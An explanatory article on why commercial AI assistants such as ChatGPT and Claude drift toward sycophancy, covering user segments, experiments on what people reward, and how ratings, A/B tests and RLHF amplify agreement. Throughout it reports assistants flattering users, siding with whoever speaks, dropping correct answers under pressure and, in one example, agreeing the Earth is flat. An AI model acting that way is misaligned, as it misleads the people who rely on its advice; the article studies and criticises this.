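# How different groups of users pull the personality of commercial AI assistants in competing directions

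## What an assistant's personality is and who the users are

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write text and carry out tasks for people who address them in ordinary language. An assistant's personality is the tone and manner it shows across conversations, such as how readily it praises, how bluntly it corrects mistakes, and whether it chats or comes straight to the point. Personality is distinct from what the assistant can do. The company that sells the assistant decides most of its personality, and customers disagree about what that personality should be.

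Users can disagree about a single habit, such as constant praise. In TechRadar's *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, the journalist Becca Caddy calls chatbots' praise off-putting and mentions people who gave up on AI because the tone nauseated them. Caddy then interviewed users who like it. One of them, Claire (Caddy changed the names), uses ChatGPT to draft emails and to work through things that have already come up in therapy. Claire shares Caddy's low opinion of the praise and finds the assistant "sycophantic to the point of being untrustworthy", but rolls their eyes and keeps using it because the approval still gives them "dopamine hits".

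The two of them agree about what the assistant is doing but differ about whether they want it. Other people have reacted as Claire does. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which flattery from a computer made people feel good and give better evaluations, even when they recognised that it was insincere or inaccurate. Caddy's interviews can't show what proportion of users resemble Claire, because there were only a handful and Caddy sought out people who enjoyed the encouragement.

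### Warmth, flattery and sycophancy

Complaints about tone often conflate warmth, flattery and sycophancy. Warmth is a friendly, empathetic or encouraging manner, and it need not involve agreeing with the user. Flattery is more praise than the user or their work merits. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, through agreement, validation or flattery, when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

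Suppose a user writes: "I've sold $900 of homemade candles in six months, so I'm quitting my job to do it full time. Good plan?" An assistant could reply in any of these ways:

- Warm and accurate: "Congratulations on those sales, it takes nerve to sell something you made yourself. I'd hold off on quitting, though. That's about $150 a month before you've paid for wax and jars. Could you keep the job until the candles cover your rent?"
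- Cold and accurate: "No. That is about $150 a month before costs. Keep the job until the income covers your rent."
- Warm and sycophantic: "What a brave decision! People clearly love your candles, and believing in yourself is the hardest part. Go for it!"

Both accurate replies contain the same advice. A user who hates the sycophantic reply and demands a colder assistant may only want accuracy, and a user who finds the cold reply unkind has not asked to be misled. People arguing about chatbot tone easily overlook that a curt reply can also be sycophantic, which makes curtness poor evidence of honesty. For example, "Yes. The sales justify it" is sycophantic even though it contains no warmth or praise.

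Du and colleagues define sycophancy more broadly, as excessive or uncritical alignment with what a user asserts. They sort it by what the assistant goes along with: a factual claim (informational sycophancy), a judgement (cognitive) or a feeling (affective). Under their definition, even an accurate answer can be sycophantic, because the defining feature is its orientation toward pleasing the user. The definition above is stricter, because it requires that the answer harm the user or distort the truth. It seems better suited to judging companies, since under the broader definition any assistant that responded kindly to someone in mourning could count as sycophantic.

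According to the same review, flattery doesn't require outright falsehood. It can work by exaggerating a real merit or leaving out a fault, which makes it harder to catch than a wrong date. The review also points out that a human flatterer wants something, whereas a language model's sycophancy comes from its training data and what its makers optimised it for. When applied to a model, "sycophancy" describes a pattern in its answers without implying a motive.

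Real conversations are often harder to classify than the candle example. Maddy, another of Caddy's interviewees, vented to ChatGPT about a breakup and found it helpful to get "some, even very generic, validation". Whether those replies were sycophantic depends on whether they left Maddy with a false picture or a worse decision, rather than on their tone, and they may well have done neither. Abbey's case is clearer. ChatGPT had been assuring Abbey that a difficult manager was behaving unacceptably, but when Abbey pasted in a conversation, it accidentally began to validate the manager's side. If a chatbot agrees with whoever appears to be speaking, its agreement is no evidence of who is right.

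### Where the manner comes from

A large language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. At that stage it can imitate almost any manner but has no settled manner of its own. The company then gives it one, partly by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on example answers so that it produces similar ones. If the examples tend to open with a kind word, the assistant's answers will too.

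The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores can be based on paid raters' choices, other models' judgements, or users' behaviour. Finally, the company writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that it places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. The company can use the system prompt to tell the model to be brief or to skip compliments, and can change these instructions without retraining the model.

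OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published after the company withdrew an overly flattering update in April 2025, names several of these levers: a written statement of principles called the Model Spec, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and system prompts. Users' tastes enter most directly through the ratings. Alan Bekker, co-founder of the conversational AI company eSelf AI, explains in TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn’t just hyping you up* that users tend to "like" overly enthusiastic answers and that the model learns from this. This is a practitioner's explanation, not a measurement, but research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is consistent with it. A 2024 paper quoted by Fortune (2026) calls sycophancy a general behaviour of AI assistants, "likely driven in part by human preference judgments". This wording leaves room for other causes, including the example answers and the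 company's own idea of good service.

Users get the assistant's default personality, whatever their tastes, unless they write custom instructions or select a preset, a ready-made personality in the settings. OpenAI conceded in the same statement that "a single default can't capture every preference," but it still had to pick one for the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

### Who the users are

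That number has since more than doubled. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, figures OpenAI gave at a press briefing in December 2026. About one weekly user in twelve therefore pays or has an employer who pays.

The paying share of ChatGPT users has grown since February 2026, when OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, according to Search Engine Land. The December total includes both consumers and businesses, so it is comparable to February's combined total of roughly 59 million, or about one user in fifteen. Comparing it with consumer subscribers alone would overstate the growth. OpenAI has not published how the December total divides between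 individuals and business seats, so there is no current figure for how many people pay for ChatGPT themselves.

How people use the assistant is better documented. The main source used to be *How People Use ChatGPT* (Aaron Chatterji and co-authors, 2025), which found that the share of requests unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. OpenAI now publishes a successor, OpenAI Signals, as a regular data release. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) describes the October 2026 edition. Each month, a language model classifies a sample of one million consumer messages from adults, using instructions from the 2025 paper. It labelled 32.2% of requests as work in September 2026, down from 51.6% in July 2024.

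Personal use rises within OpenAI's new series. The 67.8% in that series can't be read as a decline from the old series' 2025 figure of over 70%. OpenAI enlarged the sample and restated the earlier months, and the new series starts lower than the old one did.

Personal use includes much more than companionship. Practical advice is the largest topic, at 28.1% of requests, while writing accounts for about 21% and coding help for only 4.6%, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026). Someone asking how to descale a kettle and someone asking whether to leave a marriage both want advice, but they probably want the assistant to give it in different ways.

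OpenAI also leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, its agent for coding and other work, and says that the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use. Some of the fall in the work share may reflect work moving elsewhere. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business purposes inside OpenAI. If other workplaces follow, the people with the most demanding tasks will do less of their work in ChatGPT, and the feedback that shapes its personality will come increasingly from everyone else. This is conjecture, since nobody has published a count of how many people use both ChatGPT and Codex.

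### Paying, working and using a lot

Marketers call a group of customers with similar wants a segment, whether or not the company treats them as one. Chatbot users can be divided separately by whether they pay, whether they use the product for work or personal purposes, and how heavily they use it. Discussions of chatbot personality usually combine these divisions into two segments: serious users, who pay and use the product all day for work, and casual users, who do none of these things.

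Whether people pay for an AI assistant is a poor guide to whether they use it for work. In September 2026, about three-quarters of requests on ChatGPT's Free plan had nothing to do with work, and the other quarter did. On Go, the cheapest paid plan, 57.6% of requests still had nothing to do with work. One person may also use the same account for both. Maddy's employer gave her access to ChatGPT Pro, an expensive plan, and she used it on a transcript. Her plan put her in the top tier of professional users, but the conversation that mattered to her was one she had about her breakup one evening, after a couple of glasses of wine.

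These percentages also measure shares of messages, not of people, so people who send many messages count for more. If nine users each send one work request in a week and a tenth sends twenty-one personal ones, seventy percent of the requests are personal even though ninety percent of the users came for work. The real distribution is surely less lopsided, but the published shares alone cannot rule out some version of this pattern. The same caution applies to any other figure a company totals by message.

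The division between heavy and light users has the least public evidence on tone, and people move between the two groups. As time passes, users turn to ChatGPT more frequently and bring it a wider variety of tasks, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Caddy's interviews for TechRadar fit that pattern. Several of the people in the article started with reports, transcripts or exam revision and only later began to talk about a death, a breakup or a bad boss. They still make work requests, so the same person wants different things from the assistant at different times.

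### The trouble with "power user"

The phrase "power user" suggests someone who gets a lot out of a tool. In the argument over flattery, it usually means a programmer or analyst who wants answers without compliments. Such people can use AI intensively. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold between the start and middle of 2026.

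But hours of use don't identify this group. A reader commenting on *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, a post by Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, describes ChatGPT as something like a friend who is available at 3am when humans are not, and credits it with help in recovering from psychological abuse. Such a person may be among the product's heaviest and most loyal users, and they want attunement from it. The post uses "power users" in yet another sense, for people who want fine control over settings, which would include a novelist who has spent weeks perfecting an affectionate character.

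It is clearer to reserve "power user" for people who use an assistant heavily for demanding work, and to call those who use it heavily for company or support "heavy personal users". Mainstream users ask everyday questions, want everyday advice and rarely change the settings. People do not always stay in one group. Everyone Caddy interviewed who had relied heavily on AI in a bad period eventually began to find its validation hollow. One of them, Luca, turned down the chatbot's personality settings because its encouragement had started to seem disingenuous.

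There is no good public count of heavy personal users. Simo wrote that OpenAI's safety research found attachment at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations to be "extremely rare", but gave no number. Even a rate of one in ten thousand would mean 80,000 people among the 800 million users Simo cited. Harmful attachment is also much narrower than heavy personal use, so even an exact figure for it would not tell us how many heavy personal users there are.

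### The hypothesis

The usual account of the conflict is that power users dislike flattery, while mainstream users, who are far more numerous, like warmth. On this account, a company that wants to keep its mainstream users makes its assistant warmer by default, the warmth turns into sycophancy, and power users put up with it or leave.

Each step of the account could be wrong. The two groups may not differ in the way it supposes. Another reader commenting on Simo's post treats AI as a tool and so should want blunt criticism, yet complains that pushback from a model becomes paternalism when there is a job to finish. Mainstream users may not have the deciding influence over the default despite their numbers, since most of them pay nothing. And the candle example shows that warmth and sycophancy don't always occur together, so a company could in principle provide warmth without sycophancy.

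On a rival account, the conflict is mostly within individual people. Simo reports from OpenAI's user research that some people want very direct, neutral answers and some want empathy, but that most need both, depending on whether they are asking about a relationship or looking something up. Claire, who both distrusts the praise and enjoys it, is a sharper example. If the conflict is between groups, a company can relieve most of the pressure by giving each group a different assistant personality. If it is within individuals, offering a blunt setting and a warm one will not be enough, because a user who asks for honesty may still reward flattering answers.

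## What different users reward in an assistant's tone

When asked in general terms, people say they want honesty from AI. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Claire, who distrusts ChatGPT's praise but enjoys it anyway, might well have said the same. To find out what people actually reward, researchers have to give them assistants that behave differently and record which ones they rate highly, trust or want to use again.

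### People prefer to hear that they are right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two used disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they behaved badly. Each participant imagined being the person at the centre of one of four disputes, without knowing that the voters had blamed that person in all four. Participants then read a reply that either took the person's side or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

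In all three experiments, people rated the quality of an answer higher if it supported them, by 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more willing to return to the same adviser, by 0.83, 0.96 and 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, and had more trust in the adviser's competence and integrity.

The same replies made people more certain they were in the right (by 2.07, 1.55 and 1.03 points) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49). In messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

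The supportive model in the live chat endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. In a separate test of eleven models, Cheng and colleagues found that the models sided with the poster in an average of 51% of disputes where the Reddit voters had not. The rate ranged from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Qwen, a Chinese model, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

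No participant compared the two kinds of reply, so the differences are between the ratings of separate groups. Support was also compared with outright disapproval, because the researchers omitted a neutral condition after finding that people often took "neutral" replies as tacit approval. People can be expected to prefer hearing that they were right. In the live chats, it is unknown whether the 800 participants had in fact behaved badly, so some of the support may have been deserved. The Reddit disputes are clearer cases of sycophancy, but the participants there were only imagining themselves at fault.

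In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people hold short conversations with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed the user's views, one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user and offered counterarguments. All three had the same instructions on tone and conversational style. When asked which assistant they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the affirming one, compared with about 33% expected if they had chosen at random.

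People who chose the affirming assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, so the two groups apparently wanted different things from an assistant.

The appeal lasted at least three weeks. In another experiment, the team split 1,364 people between the three assistants and a group that had none, and those with an assistant discussed personal topics with it every other day. People with the affirming assistant found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral one. They also felt more understood, increasingly so as the weeks passed, even though the assistant remembered nothing between conversations. This seems to conflict with the TechRadar interviews, in which people who had leaned on AI in a bad period eventually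 found its validation hollow. Three weeks may be too short for people to become disenchanted. However, the affirming assistant left its users slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

### The reward levels off

Naveed and Fain tested whether more agreement earns an assistant more approval, using four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They gave a baseline version no special instructions and told an "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. They told a soft-sycophantic version to support the user and criticise only gently, and a hard-sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of accuracy.

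They ran all four through automated tests. In one, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. They then randomly assigned 200 people to one version each and had them discuss with it stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the assistant on five-point scales. The last two columns below show how far each version's ratings exceeded the objective version's, after statistical adjustment.

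| Version | Replies that validated the user | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 82% | – | – |
| Baseline | 78% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly liked the baseline better than the objective version and trusted it more. But Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the baseline and either sycophantic version, although the hard-sycophantic one abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure. With about fifty people per version, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but the estimates show no sign that making the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline increased satisfaction.

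These ratings alone would give a company a reason not to make its model more independent than the baseline, but no reason to make it more sycophantic. The baseline already favored the user's stated view, matching it 71.7% of the time on one set of two-answer opinion questions, compared with 54.8% for the objective version.

Participants rated discussions of policy questions that have no agreed answer, and the accuracy figures came from separate tests they never saw, so the study does not show that people prefer wrong answers. Apart from its manners, the objective version may also have been unpleasant because it made people less sure of their opinions, which few enjoy even when it is useful. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it and in 3.6% of those with the baseline.

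The objective version's independence also brought no benefit that its users could easily see. In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline. But a language model that graded the emails without being told which version had given the feedback found no significant difference in final quality. The emails were fairly simple (a complaint about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours), so honest criticism might have had more chance to improve the emails in a harder task.

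People may even trust an assistant less when it agrees too much. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) graded replies to people's problems by how strongly they validated the person. Trust and perceived competence were highest at intermediate levels of validation and lower at both extremes.

Users also seem to respond differently when an assistant agrees with them about facts than when it takes their side in a quarrel. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an early experiment with 100 people, participants worked on a task with a model that went along with factual errors. They relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less by the end. A person who can catch the assistant agreeing with a mistake has a reason to mark it down, but someone who hears that their sister was being unreasonable usually has no way to check.

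### Who differs from whom

When people chose between three assistants, a large minority (45.4%) picked the neutral or the challenging one, which the averages don't show. If power users dislike flattery and mainstream users like warmth, power users should be overrepresented in that minority.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and researchers who looked for the kind of person who rewards agreement have found little. Cheng and colleagues found that demographics, personality, attitudes to AI and AI use did not significantly change the effect of sycophancy on people's ratings. Some traits, including gender, AI use and agreeableness, were associated with the ratings, but the usual account requires the size of the effect to differ between users. Frequent users, for example, could give every assistant a higher score without caring any more or less than other people whether it agreed with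 them.

This is evidence against a large divide between users, though not strong. An experiment big enough to detect an average effect can easily miss a difference between subgroups. The participants were also all dealing with personal conflicts, so the experiment could not show whether people want a different tone in other situations. A programmer may well want support in a family quarrel and still hate compliments about their code.

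Some older research on formality comes closer to testing whether people in different professions prefer different tones. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants remember users' preferences, summarises a 2024 study in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues let people set a chatbot's formality. On average, participants chose a level between informal and moderately formal. Their choices varied with the application, but gender, age and job role did not predict them. This is only indirect evidence about preferences for praise or agreement, but if occupation were a good predictor of the tone people want, one would expect it to predict the formality they choose.

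Age and gender predict users' attitudes only a little better in another study. *Personality over Precision* (2025) reports on people's attitudes to ChatGPT, including whether they would give up some factual accuracy for a more human-like or conversational assistant. Men and women did not differ significantly on any question. Age groups differed mainly in how often they used ChatGPT and how much they trusted it. People over 55 used it less, especially compared with those aged 18 to 30, but the youngest users were not the most trusting.

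Expertise affects how much explanation people want. *Why Bother Me Again?* reports that novices using a chatbot that advised on laptops felt they learned more when it explained each technical term in one sentence. Experts would probably find the same explanations tiresome. This may account for some of the complaints about chatty assistants, since unneeded explanations make an answer slower to read, just as compliments do. The finding doesn't show whether experts mind compliments more than novices do.

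Another gap is that Cheng and colleagues, like Naveed and Fain, recruited only people in the United States. Cheng and colleagues note earlier work in which preferences for human-like AI varied across cultures, and warn that their results may not apply in places with different social norms. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have users all over the world, so an American preference for validation may be a poor guide to what most of them want.

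Most of the evidence that power users in particular dislike flattery comes from what they write online. In a Tildes forum thread with the same title as the *Science* paper *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, one programmer says they "DESPISE" the sycophancy of language models. The programmer presents code as someone else's work to get around it, and finds that Claude and Gemini then point out its faults more readily.

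Naveed and Fain's tests suggest that users get more positive feedback when they say the work is their own than when they deny writing it. They compared the baseline model's feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a statement about authorship. When the simulated user claimed to have written the work, the feedback became more positive in 79.5% of the comparisons that had a winner. When the user denied having written it, the figure was 45.6%, close to even. People who want their work checked therefore have a practical reason to object to this extra positivity, whether or not they like the tone.

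One angry post can't show how common the attitude is among programmers, and people who are content with an assistant's manner rarely start threads about it. It's also unclear from the post whether the programmer dislikes flattery in general or only when looking for bugs.

### The same person wants different things

The support people say they want depends partly on who would provide it. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate the support they would want, either from an AI or from someone close to them. People wanted more emotional support (by 0.77 standard deviations) and more recognition of their strengths (by 0.64) from someone close to them than from an AI. There was no significant difference for practical advice or new perspectives.

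People who sincerely say they come to an assistant for advice can still reward it for comfort. The researchers had 391 other people discuss a personal situation with either the affirming or the neutral assistant. The affirming one scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support and 0.73 higher on recognition, the kinds of support that people had said they wanted from friends and family. The usefulness of the information did not differ significantly between the two. The majority who later chose the affirming assistant did so largely because it made them feel understood.

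Subject matter also changes how the assistant behaves. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users, and identified roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. An automated grader then looked for sycophancy by judging whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

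The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some of these, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

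These figures describe what Claude did, which is not necessarily what its users wanted, though how often users pushed back is one clue. They did so in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. One reading is that people contest relationship advice more than other advice, and that the model gives way. People may also argue more when the model seems likely to yield, which could explain part of the correlation. The grader was a Claude model, which may misjudge conversations in which the user had a good point.

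If this pattern holds, someone who accepts blunt advice about a budget may resist it about a breakup, and an assistant could become franker in one area and softer in the other without anyone asking for it. *Why Bother Me Again?* reports that most of the research it covers also found that responses depended on the situation. In one experiment, people judged a formal chatbot more appropriate only when it was asking for their medical history.

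Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference across personal topics in how often people chose the affirming assistant. The difference may be larger between personal and non-personal topics, but the experiment covered only personal ones, so it could not test this.

Anthropic used the patterns of pushback it found to write artificial relationship conversations for training its next models. It then tested those models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas. Anthropic cautions that it can't attribute the change to the new training data alone, because much else changes between models. Anthropic doesn't report whether users liked the franker answers.

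### Whether warmth can come without agreement

An assistant could give the candle seller in the earlier example the same sound advice in a warm or a cold tone. If a company can build an assistant that reliably keeps its advice the same in either tone, power users and mainstream users disagree only about style, and the company can give each group the tone it prefers without misleading anyone. If a warmer assistant also tends to agree with users more, people who want warmth will get somewhat less accurate answers, and other users may too if they share the same default.

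Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how training models to sound warmer affects their answers. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, containing 3,667 answers, and told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer in a warmer style without changing its meaning or factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They asked the original and warm versions factual questions, including medical ones and ones that invited conspiracy theories.

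The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions. Their error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.43 points.

The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened where a friend might be tempted to tell a white lie. It reached 11.9 points when the message expressed sadness. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed emotion. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes, then agrees that it is flat.

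Fine-tuning can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models also scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model. They were therefore still as capable in general, but seem to have become less willing to correct people.

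The warm training examples were supposed to contain the same facts as the originals, so little in them would have taught the models to be wrong. The researchers suggest that warmth and accommodation often occur together in the human writing that models learn from, so training a model to be warmer also makes it more accommodating. For example, people soften hard truths for those they care about.

These results don't rule out an assistant that is both warm and accurate. The researchers do not claim that every way of making a model warmer would have the same effect, and when they asked for warmth through a system prompt instead of fine-tuning, the losses were smaller and less consistent. Commercial companies also have more elaborate training methods than this experiment used, and could reward warmth and accuracy together.

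The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* tested cold training on only two models, and the version published in *Nature* replaced "makes" in the title with the more cautious "can". In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) pair disagreeable users with warm, calming replies to examine whether this loss of reliability is inherent in empathy or comes from how researchers build the training data. For now it seems reasonable to treat agreement as a common side effect of warmth that a company has to work to prevent.

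A warm and honest assistant would settle the conflict only if it satisfied users who like warmth, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. In one of their experiments on Reddit disputes, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied both the reply's verdict and its manner, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Agreeing with the user raised the ratings, but warmth had no significant effect of its own on perceived quality, trust or willingness to return. In the choice between three assistants, all three had the same instructions on tone, and a majority of participants still preferred the one that agreed with them.

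So people reward agreement itself, at least in part, and a kind tone may not satisfy them if the assistant says they were wrong.

Other research on warmth gives mixed results. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse. Some effects may depend on whether people take part in the conversation. *Why Bother Me Again?* describes research in which people who read a dialogue found the chatbot more caring when it expressed sympathy, but people who used the live chatbot did not, overall. Cheng and colleagues tested tone using written replies to imagined disputes, so their results may be weak evidence about warmth over months of use.

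Flattery can make agreement less appealing. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either took the participant's side or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants then rated, among other things, how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

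| Manner | Took the user's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Sun and Wang found that people judged a chatbot that paid compliments more authentic if it stayed balanced, but judged a neutral one more authentic if it agreed with them. They think that praise and agreement together make people suspect a motive, while agreement from a plain-spoken chatbot seems sincere. People who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. Cheng and colleagues found a related pattern in their experiment on tone, where agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less if the reply was also warm.

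The effect was small. The combination of manner and agreement explained about 2% of the variation in perceived authenticity, and participants barely noticed the difference in manner, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81. The neutral chatbot was also more formal, so formality could be part of the explanation. However, compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, which was also associated with greater trust.

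Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that power users are asking for honesty when they ask for less flattery. An assistant that stops complimenting them but keeps agreeing could seem more trustworthy to them without being more honest. The programmer who disguises who wrote the code can check whether the assistant finds the bugs, which is a better test than its tone.

Research under way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology may show who benefits from which combination. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project in which the postdoctoral researchers Rui Zuo and Raphaël Raux separate two kinds of sycophancy. They call it numerical sycophancy when an assistant moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief. Verbal sycophancy is flattery, reassurance and a pleasant tone, whether or not the answer is right, so it includes some of what has so far been called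 plain warmth.

Zuo and Raux plan to measure both in leading models and vary them separately in experiments to see how each affects people's decisions. They will also ask people how confident they were to begin with and how much sycophancy they noticed. The project has not yet reported results.

Zuo and Raux aim to find the right amount of verbal sycophancy for each user. A company might turn it up for an insecure new employee, for example, and turn it down for an experienced manager who wants only the facts. This resembles the usual distinction between mainstream and power users, but Zuo and Raux judge a manner by whether it helps people rely on an assistant to the right degree, which may not be the manner they would choose. A nervous employee may ignore good advice unless it comes with encouragement, while someone who already believes everything the assistant says may enjoy the encouragement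 just as much but be better off without it.

Personalisation of this kind also requires changing the tone without changing the answers. Researchers can do this in an experiment, but a company that trains its model to sound more encouraging may also make it more likely to agree with users' mistakes, as Ibrahim and colleagues found.

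## How ratings and A/B tests turn approval into model behaviour

The people in these experiments gave higher ratings to assistants that took their side. ChatGPT's users also show approval, by clicking a thumb under an answer or returning the next day, and OpenAI uses this feedback at two stages. During training, ratings can contribute to the reward signal. After training, OpenAI tests finished versions on some of its users to see which they prefer. Users' preference for agreement can influence the assistant at either stage, and in April 2025 it did so at both.

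### From candidate to launch

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them. They fine-tuned the model and then applied reinforcement learning with several reward signals. OpenAI chose how much weight to give each signal, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec, and whether users liked it.

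In spring 2025 a candidate then went through four kinds of check:

1. Offline evaluations: the model answers fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding, chat and personality. No users take part.
2. "Vibe checks": staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the model and judge whether it feels helpful and respectful.
3. Safety evaluations: these could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with malicious users and with high-stakes topics such as suicide.
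4. A small A/B test: some users get the candidate, and OpenAI compares thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

OpenAI lists the A/B test last, but *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, puts the vibe check after it. The order matters because experts who do the vibe check before the A/B test can stop a candidate model without having to argue against favourable results.

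Thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage data measure different things. Thumbs ratings come only from people who choose to click. Side-by-side comparisons show which of two answers someone prefers before they have had time to use either. Usage data covers everyone, including people who never rate anything, but it doesn't distinguish those who return because the assistant solved a problem from those who return for the praise.

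### How training exaggerates a preference

A company usually turns people's choices into a reward by training a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score *r* and calculates the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the agreeable answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

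Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give answers that score highly. A common version also penalises the model for straying from its original behaviour, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. When the penalty is small, a slight majority preference among raters can become nearly universal behaviour. In an invented example, 60% of raters prefer an agreeable answer, which scores 0.41 higher than the alternative. In theory, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β). If the model originally gave each answer half the time, then with β = 1 it would give the agreeable one 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1, it would give that answer about 98% of the time, and the 40% of raters who chose the other answer would hardly ever get it.

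*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes an assistant more agreeable. According to a summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of the change depends on the covariance between endorsing the user and earning reward across the original model's answers. Training therefore makes an assistant more agreeable if its agreeable answers already earn more reward on average than its other answers. A company whose users like agreement can still avoid this drift if another signal, such as one for correctness, lowers the reward for those answers enough.

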